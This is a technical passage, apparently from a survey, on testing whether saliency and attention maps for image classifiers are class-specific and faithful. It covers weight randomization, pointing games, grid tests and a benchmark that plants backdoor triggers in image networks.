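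Going by the $p$-values in *CASE*, Grad-CAM++ passed on VGG and ConvNeXt, where Grad-CAM did not, which seems to contradict Khakzar and colleagues. But on VGG, masking the top pixels of Grad-CAM++ lowered the confidence by only 0.102, compared with 0.133 for Grad-CAM. Its two maps overlapped less, but the pixels they marked were less important. Khakzar and colleagues noticed arbitrary highlighted areas in Grad-CAM++ maps, and such areas could reduce the overlap without adding information about the class. The stability check described earlier would show whether this happened.

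### Attention maps have no target class

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, often 14 × 14 of them, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one class token that belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token collects information from all the tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens. These proportions form the attention matrix $A_l$ of layer $l$. Row $i$ contains the proportions that token $i$ takes from each token, which add up to one. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrix. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes the logits from the class token.

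A raw attention map shows the class token's row in the last layer, arranged as a grid of patches. Attention rollout combines all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the matrices:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

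Neither raw attention nor rollout involves a target class. The network computes all its attention matrices before it computes any logit, so each photograph has a single rollout map for all 1,000 classes, and the correlation between the maps for any two classes is exactly 1. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes raw attention as "not necessarily class-specific", which is too weak, because raw attention is never class-specific. Guided backpropagation does start from the chosen logit, although the choice has little effect on the map.

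A rollout map can still look like a good explanation. During training, the network learns to gather into the class token whatever information helps classify the image, so the map often covers the object the network recognised.

Some researchers use rollout with this limitation in mind. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies it to photographs that each contain one labelled bird, to show where the network attends in general, and adds a gradient-weighted map for claims about a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers rollout because it is computed directly from the transformer's own routing of information, and states that the result does not depend on which logit is highest. Both uses are reasonable as long as the caption does not present the rollout map as evidence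 for a class.

Not all CAM methods can target a class. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM can produce one map per class, whereas Eigen-CAM's maps cannot be class-specific.

### Adding a class to attention

The usual remedy is to multiply each attention value by the derivative of the target logit with respect to that value. *There is More to Attention* (2025) does this separately for each head $h$:

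$$\hat{A}_h^{(l,c)} = A_h^{(l)} \odot \nabla A_h^{(l,c)} + I$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose the class token takes 0.4 of its information from a cat patch, 0.4 from a dog patch and the rest from elsewhere. If the derivatives of the "dog" logit are −1 for the cat patch and 2 for the dog patch, the products are −0.4 and 0.8. If the derivatives of the "cat" logit are 2 for the cat patch and −1 for the dog patch, the products are 0.8 and −0.4. Attention alone would give both patches 0.4 for either class.

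Gradient-weighted attention maps often look more focused than plain rollout. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compared rollout with two gradient-weighted versions. All three marked a widened pancreatic duct, a secondary sign of pancreatic cancer, and the gradient-weighted maps were less diffuse. But the gradients were computed for the predicted class, so the comparison can't show how much the maps would change for a different diagnosis.

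Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, measured that change. For each of 800 ImageNet pictures, they computed maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, then converted the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two maps into a score. They give the formula as $1 - \rho/2$, which would score identical maps at 0.5, but they report 0.000 for rollout, which produces the same map for both classes. Their numbers fit $(1-\rho)/2$ instead, so the table uses that formula to convert the scores for two sizes of transformer back into correlations.

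| Method | How the class enters | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Not at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GMAR | One gradient-based weight per head | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Gradients weight the entries of each attention matrix | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| LeGrad | Gradients with respect to attention, summed over layers | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | One averaged gradient per channel | 0.48 | 0.29 |

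Rollout's score has to be zero, apart from numerical error, because the same calculation produces both maps. Jo and colleagues instead say that the score was extremely small and rounded to zero.

The result for *GMAR* (2025) is more informative because it shows that a method that uses gradients is not necessarily class-sensitive. GMAR gives each attention head a single weight and then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. A head's weight applies to the whole image, like a channel's weight in Grad-CAM, but a layer of ViT-B has only 12 heads, compared with 768 channels. The weighted matrices also contain no negative numbers, so multiplying many of them can average away the differences between classes, as with the positive relevance rules.

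The method of Chefer and colleagues is finer, since it uses a separate derivative for each entry of the attention matrix, but it still ranked the patches almost identically for both classes on ViT-B. One likely reason is that it also keeps only positive products and multiplies non-negative matrices from layer to layer. Some of the agreement may also be correct, because the runner-up is often a similar class.

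Jo and colleagues propose a method that uses a Grad-CAM map to steer rollout towards the patches that matter for the target class. Its correlations were 0.48 and 0.29, the same as Grad-CAM's. When they removed the Grad-CAM map, the correlation returned to 1.00. When they ran ordinary rollout and multiplied only the finished map by Grad-CAM's, it was 0.50 on ViT-B. Nearly all of the method's class sensitivity therefore comes from Grad-CAM rather than from attention.

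Grad-CAM's lead in the table needs a stability check, because part of the difference between its two class maps on a transformer may be instability. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured how much maps for the predicted class change when the picture changes slightly, with higher scores meaning less stable maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on a ResNet-50 but 1.94 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Rollout was the most stable method on that transformer, at 0.09.

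On ViT-B/16, the strongest point in Grad-CAM++ maps fell inside the box around the object in 49% of pictures, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM and 61% for a random point. Nishankar and colleagues also found Grad-CAM++ maps extremely unstable there, although a few extreme pictures inflate the average instability.

The choice of layer also matters for transformers. The classifier in ViT-B/16 uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect any logit. Their derivatives are zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed from them would be blank for every class. Nishankar and colleagues therefore computed the map from the tokens that enter the last layer. They could compute rollout maps only for ViT-B/16, because the other six transformers in their benchmark lack the class token that rollout needs.

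## Randomizing the network's weights as a second check

A class-sensitivity test changes the target class but not the network. A second check is to replace learned weights with random ones and compute the map again for the same class. If the map stays the same, it can't show anything the network had learned in those weights.

### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers of a trained network in a cascade, starting with the top layer and adding the next layer down at each step until no learned weights were left. They computed a new map after each step. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They compared each map with the original by SSIM and by Spearman correlation, using both signed and absolute values for the latter. They also correlated the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strongly edges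 run in each direction within small cells of an image.

Their second test instead shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. On new pictures, this network does no better than chance. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relation between pictures and labels. The test requires training a second network, and the researchers ran it only on two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes).

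| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, the object stays visible | Signs change, the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

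Guided Grad-CAM did not change in the cascade either.

The object stays visible in gradient times input after the weights are randomized because pixels with the value zero, such as the black background of a digit, get a score of zero whatever the weights are. Suppose that the same 80% of pixels are zero in the original map and the randomized one, and that the other values are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The Spearman correlation between the maps is then about 0 if the signs are kept and 0.98 if absolute values are used.

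The guided backpropagation result comes partly from a bug in the original code. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the cascade, and confirmed that the bug had kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomized. The failure at the top of the network is real, because in their own run the guided backpropagation map stayed identical after they randomized the last layer of a VGG-16. But the claim that the map never changes, however many layers are randomized, is wrong. The analysis by Nie and colleagues also suggests that the map should change, since trained filters return mostly outlines and random filters return the whole photograph.

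Adebayo and colleagues also show an X-ray from a challenge on estimating children's bone age. For this image, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one. The bug may have affected this comparison, since every layer was randomized.

### The last layer and the target class

The first step of the cascade is closely related to changing the target class. Asking for "boxer" instead of "tiger cat" swaps one row of the last layer's weights, $w_{\text{cat}}$, for another, $w_{\text{boxer}}$. Randomizing the layer replaces $w_{\text{cat}}$ with a row $r$ of random numbers. The gradients in the three cases are

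$$G\,w_{\text{cat}}, \qquad G\,w_{\text{boxer}}, \qquad G\,r$$

where $G$ is the product of all the matrices below the last layer, which is the same each time. A method that ignores which row it starts from will therefore return the same map in all three cases. Attention rollout is the extreme example, because it never uses the last layer.

Sixt and colleagues ran both tests and found the same two groups of methods. The modified backpropagation methods whose signals converge scored close to 1 in both tests, while the maps from the other methods changed with the class and the weights. With the z-plus rule, a random last layer can give the target a negative logit, which reverses the sign of the whole map without changing its pattern. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity so that a reversed sign would not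 count as a pass.

Even at this first step, the two tests can give different results, because learned rows can share something that a random row lacks. In the three-pixel network used earlier, the logit maps $(2, 0, 13)$ and $(0, 2, 13)$ had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A row of random numbers centred on zero has, on average, a similarity of 0 to either map. The gradient map for this network would fail the class swap but pass the randomization test, because the similarity comes from the learned weights, not the method.

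*FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) studies networks that recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Saini and Manikandan randomized a MobileNetV2 step by step from the classifier down. For each step, they report the Spearman correlation between the resulting map and the original, averaged over 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Randomized part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
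| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The first row shows that SmoothGrad kept most of its ranking of the pixels after the network had lost everything that distinguishes one disease from another. Judged by the last row alone, the methods seem about equally good. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the check. But they took absolute values of the gradients, which can make unrelated maps look alike, so the signed maps might have done better.

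### What changes when deeper layers are random

Randomizing a lower layer also changes the forward pass. The photograph produces different activations, ReLU masks and attention matrices, so a map computed from these will change even if it ignores the target class. Attention rollout, for example, stays the same when only the classification layer is randomized but changes when the attention layers are. A method can therefore pass the test on a fully randomized network and still return the same map for every class.

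Composites of LRP rules are an intermediate case. In the cascade on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite maps changed only in how strongly each region was coloured, much as they do when the class changes. Maps that change only in this way can pass a test that uses a single similarity score for the whole map.

### Does the outcome depend on the pictures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained and a randomized network can be alike because both are correct. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, a correct map for it marks the digit, as does a correct map for the trained network. Most ImageNet pictures also show one centred object. The similarity may therefore come from the task, in which case it is not evidence about the method.

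They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- For half of the MNIST pictures, they deleted the lower part of the digit, and the network had to tell whether a picture was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, so the network could ignore the other picture.

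Guided backpropagation passed the randomization check on these tasks. Its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for randomized networks, and in the tasks with several objects they marked the object that determined the label. The plain gradient did equally well.

The experiments support the claim that the choice of task matters, although Yona and Greenfeld show example maps and report no similarity scores. The experiments don't show that guided backpropagation depends on the class, because they compare each network with an entirely random one and each map explains a single label. After training on the espresso task, the lower layers may respond less to baboons, which would remove the baboon from the map for every class. Computing the "banana" map of the same picture would have tested this.

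Success on a specially designed task also doesn't help someone who needs to explain an ordinary ImageNet classifier, for which the map barely changes when the last layer is randomized. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the network, but they object that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to tell methods apart.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the modified backpropagation methods more directly, arguing that their maps do reflect the key information in the picture that the network used. That could be true even of a map that is the same for every class, since a network uses much of the same information to compute all its scores. Adebayo and colleagues had already allowed that a map unaffected by the weights might reveal something about the architecture and be useful where knowing the architecture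 is enough, but knowing the architecture isn't enough to explain why a network chose one class over another.

### Noisy maps score best

Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that, among maps whose covariance with the original is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random noise achieves this. For two maps with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the lowest expected value is at most

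$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

With the usual constant of 0.0009 and variances of 0.05, that is about 0.009. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same effect when they calibrated their similarity measures. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. They wanted to confirm that a high similarity score is meaningful, but the result also implies that a method can get a nearly perfect score on the randomization test by producing noise. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well on the test.

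Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because randomization leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Pixels that the remaining learned layers ignore must stay blank, as described earlier. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Take two groups of units, one with activations $K$ times as large as the other. The probability that the weak group's total outweighs a positive total from the strong group is

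$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak units}}{\text{number of strong units}}}$$

For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many weak units, so the argument is weaker when the active region is tiny. In a VGG-16 with random upper layers, LRP maps still marked a fish's outline and a golf flagstick but left a lake and the grass blank.

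Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the output had barely changed either.

They suggest either comparing the maps only at pixels to which the remaining learned layers respond, or subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections and testing what is left. They concede that both repairs are hard to define in general, and that the second has to be worked out for each architecture. Until that is done, they would use the test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, not to choose between two methods that pass. A simpler precaution is to record how much the logits change at each step, and to expect a different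 map only when the logits change.

These objections are weaker for the last layer. No skip connection bypasses the final classifier in a ResNet, so randomizing its weights replaces all the logits. Strong activations can still dominate the map, but their signs in the map should change, which a signed comparison will detect.

### When the measure decides the result

The same maps can score as more or less similar depending on the measure. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that after full randomization of a VGG-16, LRP maps made with the ε rule kept a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the originals and a HOG correlation of 0.46. The gap could be wider for KernelSHAP, which divides the photograph into patches, hides random sets of them and uses the changes in the output to estimate a single contribution value for each patch. If the borders between patches follow edges in the photograph,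 the outlines in the map can stay in place while random weights change the values inside them. A low rank correlation would then be more relevant than the familiar outlines, which might mislead a viewer.

Other studies disagree about which correlation to use. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based weather models, uses Pearson correlation because the many values near zero in its maps would inflate Spearman correlation. In the example with 80% zeros, the absolute values have a Pearson correlation of 0.58 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a vision transformer and found more similarity by Pearson than by rank correlation. A few very bright pixels that stay in place could produce this, since they affect Pearson correlation far more than a ranking. Neither measure is always stricter, so it is safer to report both, with signs.

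*Playing the Network Backward* uses the Hellinger distance to compare the routes that relevance takes through two networks, rather than the finished maps. The distance is 0 if the networks distribute relevance over the same routes in the same way and 1 if they share no route. Across pictures, it was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps (a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value). The distance can help a developer find where a method loses information, but someone reading a heatmap doesn't see the routes.

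### Using the test after a class swap

If the maps for two classes look alike, randomizing only the last layer can help explain why. If a map stays the same, the method probably ignores the class. If it changes, the method responds to the class's row of weights, and the similarity more likely comes from evidence the classes share or from a common term in their logits. In that case, a contrastive map may separate them. The check requires one new map for each random draw and no training. Several draws are better than one, and *GNN-VIEW* uses five.

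Even if the maps for two classes differ, randomizing all the network's weights can expose a method whose patterns don't depend on those weights. A program that paints a fixed half of every picture for each class passes the class swap perfectly, but its maps stay the same after randomization. An edge drawing multiplied by the target's logit also keeps its pattern, and at most its strength and sign change. The gradient map passes both tests, but so would random noise generated anew for each map, so the stability check is still necessary.

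## Checking that class-specific maps point to the right evidence

A method can return different maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" that are both wrong, for example if each peaks at a different irrelevant spot. Even after a method passes the class-sensitivity test, we therefore need to check whether each map marks evidence for its own class. Nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network relies on, so most checks use images for which we know where the evidence should be.

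### The pointing game

The pointing game, which showed Grad-CAM's weakness at earlier layers, counts a hit if the strongest point of a class's map lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. People mark the objects by drawing boxes around them. The final score is the average of the hit rates for each class.

Rebuffi and colleagues scored the methods on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and on a "difficult" subset, in which the objects of the requested class cover less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other class is present. The table shows results for a ResNet50, using the best single layer for each method.

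| Method | All photographs (%) | Difficult ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7 | 82.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5 | 71.5 |
| Gradient map | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 67.9 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 |

Suppose a method ignores the class but always points to some object. It scores a hit whenever the photograph contains only one class. If the photograph contains two classes in separate places, it hits one and misses the other. If 70% of the test cases come from single-class photographs and the rest from two-class photographs like these, the method would score $0.7 \times 100\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 85\%$, which is more than guided backpropagation achieved on all photographs.

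Such a method is easier to detect on difficult photographs. Contrastive excitation backpropagation outscored guided backpropagation by 8.4 points on all photographs and by 14.3 points on the difficult ones. On VGG16, the gradient map and Grad-CAM both scored 86.6% on all photographs, but on the difficult ones the gradient map scored 66.4% and Grad-CAM scored 74.0%.

A score of 67.9% is surprisingly high for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class. One reason may be that boxes of different classes often overlap, as when a person rides a horse, so a single point can hit both. The strongest point can also move from one class's map to another's while the ranking of the other pixels stays almost the same. Smaller objects are harder for any method to hit, so class insensitivity only partly explains the drop on difficult photographs. The restricted game of Khakzar and colleagues,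 which reuses the top class's map for every object, isolates the effect of the class better.

The game is also lenient, because it checks only one point and the boxes are often large. In the ImageNet benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, some methods scored a perfect 1.00. When the researchers instead measured the share of the map's total that lay inside the object's exact outline, those scores fell to about 0.5. No method exceeded 0.60, and a random map scored 0.18. Part of the drop comes from counting every pixel instead of one.

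*Playing the Network Backward* points out that coarse maps have a further advantage in the Quantus version of the game. When several pixels tie for the highest value, Quantus counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. In a map made of large patches, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. Picking one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which give each patch a single value.

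Measures that use the whole map can also disagree. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested saliency methods on photographs of industrial products with marked defects. On one collection, RISE ranked a random defect pixel above a random pixel outside the defect 95.9% of the time. But only 3.1% of the sum of its map's positive values lay on the defect, compared with 2.9% for a random map. RISE probably gave nearly every pixel a positive value, so the large background contributed far more to the sum than the small defect, even though defect pixels usually ranked higher.

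### Four pictures in a grid

The grid pointing game, or GridPG, combines four pictures of different classes into one 2 × 2 image. One computes a map for each of the four classes and measures how much of its positive total falls on the matching tile:

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{tile } c} M_c^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} M_c^+(p)}$$

Here $M_c^+(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A map that spreads its values evenly scores 25%.

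A method that returns the same map for every class also averages 25%, even if that map lies entirely on one tile. The four scores have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so the scores sum to 1. The grid test therefore includes a class-sensitivity test, provided that every tile's class is explained in each grid. Danese and colleagues do this, with 500 grids for each network. If a study explains only one class per grid, a method that always marks the most striking tile may score above 25%.

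Gairola and colleagues used the same measure in their 2025 comparison of final layers.

Wróbel and colleagues published scores for vision transformers in February 2026. Their method, DAVE, leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights and other internal switches, then averages the result over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. They also measured what share of each map fell inside the object's bounding box on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table compares the two measures for ViT-B and for a DINO transformer, which learned its features without labels.

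| Method | ViT-B, share in box (%) | ViT-B, grid (%) | DINO, share in box (%) | DINO, grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.3 | 32.7 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.5 | 39.9 | 72.2 | 37.0 |
| LeGrad | 80.1 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 29.0 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 60.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 | 37.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 80.8 | 55.0 | 81.6 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 78.6 | 60.2 | 83.4 | 51.3 |

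On the DINO network, LeGrad placed 82.3% of its positive values inside the object's box, the second-best result. On the grid it scored 29.0%, barely more than a map that ignores the class would score. Its maps located objects but hardly distinguished the object of the requested class from the other three.

Chefer and colleagues' method scored 55.0% on ViT-B, but in Jo and colleagues' experiment, a version of it gave nearly the same ranking for the two most likely classes. These results are compatible because the most likely classes are often names for the same object, while the tiles show different objects.

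Wróbel and colleagues drop any grid in which a map has no positive values. A method is therefore not penalized for returning a blank map, so a report should include the number of dropped grids.

### Evidence from another tile

A faithful map can score below 100%. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The network classified each picture correctly on its own. In the grid, however, its convolutional layers process all four tiles, and the network averages the tiles' class scores into one logit per class. Features of the second dog therefore raise the logit of the first dog's breed, so a faithful map has to mark both dogs.

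Researchers often select pictures that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, which makes such overlap less likely but doesn't exclude it. Rao and colleagues exclude it in their DiFull test by changing the network so that each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other tiles cannot affect that tile's score, so any value that the map for that score assigns to them must be an error.

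They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that marks everything typical of the class will mark both tiles, although only one contributed to the score. Grad-CAM incorrectly marked both tiles when they showed butterflies. Averaging the derivatives is enough to cause this error, because it gives both butterflies the same channel weights even though the score depends on only one.

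Networks in ordinary use don't process parts of the image separately like this. DiPart, a less artificial version of the test, processes the whole grid together but still gives each tile its own classifier. Some information can cross the border between tiles, because filters near the border take input from both sides.

Rao and colleagues also found that much of the difference between methods disappears when they all explain the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the classifier above the last convolutional layer, while a gradient map explains the entire network. As they recommend, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests most of its 12 methods, including guided backpropagation, at both the input and the last spatial layer.

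None of these tests checks the details within a tile. A program that fills the correct tile with a single colour scores 100% on the grid and in DiFull.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can know more precisely where the evidence is if they put it there themselves. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network predict a chosen class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Their benchmark, BackX, works as follows:

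1. Add the trigger to some of the training pictures, change their labels to the chosen class and retrain the network.
2. Take a new picture, add the trigger and compute a map for the chosen class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the picture without the trigger.
4. Check how much of the trigger the map found and whether the network returns to its original prediction.

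Let $x$ be the clean picture, $\tilde{x}$ the picture with the trigger and $\hat{x}$ the repaired one. Let $t$ be the trigger's class and $y$ the true class. The benchmark then measures the change in both scores:

$$\text{trigger effect left} = \frac{S_t(\hat{x}) - S_t(x)}{S_t(\tilde{x}) - S_t(x)}, \qquad \text{true class restored} = \frac{S_y(\hat{x}) - S_y(\tilde{x})}{S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde{x})}$$

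A perfect repair gives 0 for the first quantity and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues measure both because a method might find pixels that affect the chosen class's score but aren't the reason for the prediction. Replacing those pixels would lower $S_t$ without restoring $S_y$. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the score of the trigger's class than at restoring the score of the true class.

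The benchmark also compares maps of the logit with maps of the probability. Gradient methods and methods such as integrated gradients located the trigger better with logits, while Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better with probabilities. The difference shrank as the number of classes increased from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. A likely reason is that many weak rival classes cancel one another out, which also brought the weighted contrast close to the logit map in the bird experiments. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that the softmax spreads probability more evenly over many classes, but this is less likely because a confident network still assigns nearly all of the probability to one class.

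Wang and Wang's contrastive score did about as well as the chosen setting for FullGrad and the integration methods, but not for Grad-CAM or the gradient methods. Gradient methods found the trigger more reliably when the researchers took absolute values, although this can hide differences between classes. A strong trigger stands out by the size of its gradient, so finding it doesn't require the sign.

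BackX left out LRP and plain guided backpropagation, so it doesn't test the best-known class-insensitive methods. It also computes the map only for the trigger's class. It would be useful to also compute one for the true class, where the trigger should not appear as supporting evidence. If a method highlights the trigger in both maps, it locates a conspicuous pattern but doesn't show which class that pattern supports.

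In November 2026, Danese and colleagues published a newer test with planted evidence. A network has to detect whether an artificial scene contains a checkerboard, 16 to 256 pixels wide, among squares with other repeating patterns. Their method repeatedly subdivides the regions of the picture that change the network's score when hidden. It pointed to the checkerboard in at least 99.5% of cases, even in scenes 8,192 pixels wide. The other squares expose methods that mark any regular texture. But the network answers only one yes-or-no question, so the test provides little information about whether a map can distinguish the evidence for rival classes.

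### Removing the marked pixels

Removal tests can check a map on ordinary photographs and unmodified networks by removing pixels in order of importance on the map and recording how the class score changes. If the most important pixels are removed first, the score should fall quickly. Wróbel and colleagues remove the least important pixels first, so for a good map the probability stays high for as long as possible.

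The target's score alone can't show whether the removed pixels explain the choice between two classes. The two dog breeds from the beginning illustrate why, with scores $S_{\text{boxer}} = 3f + 2b$ and $S_{\text{mastiff}} = 3f + 2m$, where $f$ stands for fur, $b$ for a boxer's muzzle and $m$ for a mastiff's wrinkles. Suppose a picture of a boxer has $f = b = 1$ and $m = 0$.

| Removed | Boxer score | Mastiff score | Difference |
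|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Muzzle | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the fur lowers the boxer score most but doesn't change the boxer's lead over the other class. Removing the muzzle lowers the score less but eliminates that lead. A test of a contrastive map should therefore record the difference between the two classes' logits.

This version also detects class-insensitive methods. Removing what the boxer map marks as positive should reduce the boxer's lead over the mastiff, and removing what the mastiff map marks as positive should increase it. If the two maps are identical, both removals produce the same picture, so at least one of these predictions must fail. Wang and Wang's blurring experiment worked similarly, measuring a class's share of the two leading classes' combined probability.

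Removing part of a picture produces an image unlike anything the network saw in training, so a drop in the score may come from the missing evidence or from the picture's strange appearance. Networks can react strongly to much smaller changes. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased that to 85%.

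A removed region can also reveal information through its outline, as when removing a dog leaves a dog-shaped blank. Rao and colleagues note that a network can respond to the shape and position of such a patch, whatever colour fills it. BackX reduces both problems by inserting pixels from a clean version of the same picture, which lacks the evidence, but no such version exists for an ordinary photograph.

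Random maps show how much of a result comes from damage to the picture. On the defect photographs where RISE ranked pixels so well, Danese and colleagues' removal test gave a random map 0.927 and LIME 1.130, where lower is better. Removing random pixels lowered the score more than removing the pixels LIME ranked as most important. Scattered holes may disturb a network more than one compact hole does, so a fairer control would remove random regions of the same size and shape as those on the map.

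### Do large gradients mark the evidence?

Retraining a network on the altered pictures means it is tested on the kind of picture it was trained on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used this approach to test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They trained one new network on pictures that kept only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients, and another on pictures that kept only the $k$% with the smallest. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It should be positive if large gradients mark useful pixels, and it averages zero for a random ranking.

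The result was positive for a small fully connected network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and near zero for most values of $k$ on Fashion MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the class than those with the largest. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image gave positive results on all four datasets.

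Because the new networks may use different features from the original, DiffROAR measures which pixels contain information about the class, not which pixels the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore also created BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the relevant region. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern with no information about the label, one above the other in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. But the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

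When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the gradient maps marked only the digit. They conclude that the gradient also marks places where evidence appears in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage.

A linear classifier can show the effect. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, and the only nonzero one is among the first five. Its value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The score $S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every picture correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five pixels, whichever of them contains the evidence. For a more general version of this dataset, Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients in every block where evidence can appear. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, but the wide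 networks they trained behaved the same way.

These gradients correctly describe how the network responds to changes, since changing one of the four empty pixels would change the score. They show where evidence would matter, so it is a mistake to read them as a map of the evidence the network used. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects the ten-pixel example because the empty pixels are zero, but it would not necessarily remove the square pattern in BlockMNIST, because the pattern's pixels aren't zero.

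### What the impossibility theorems exclude

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as integrated gradients and SHAP, including KernelSHAP. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the average score for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the value it would get on its own.

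For a score that depends on a single pixel, these two properties fix the pixel's value as

$$\phi = f(x) - f(x_{\text{baseline}})$$

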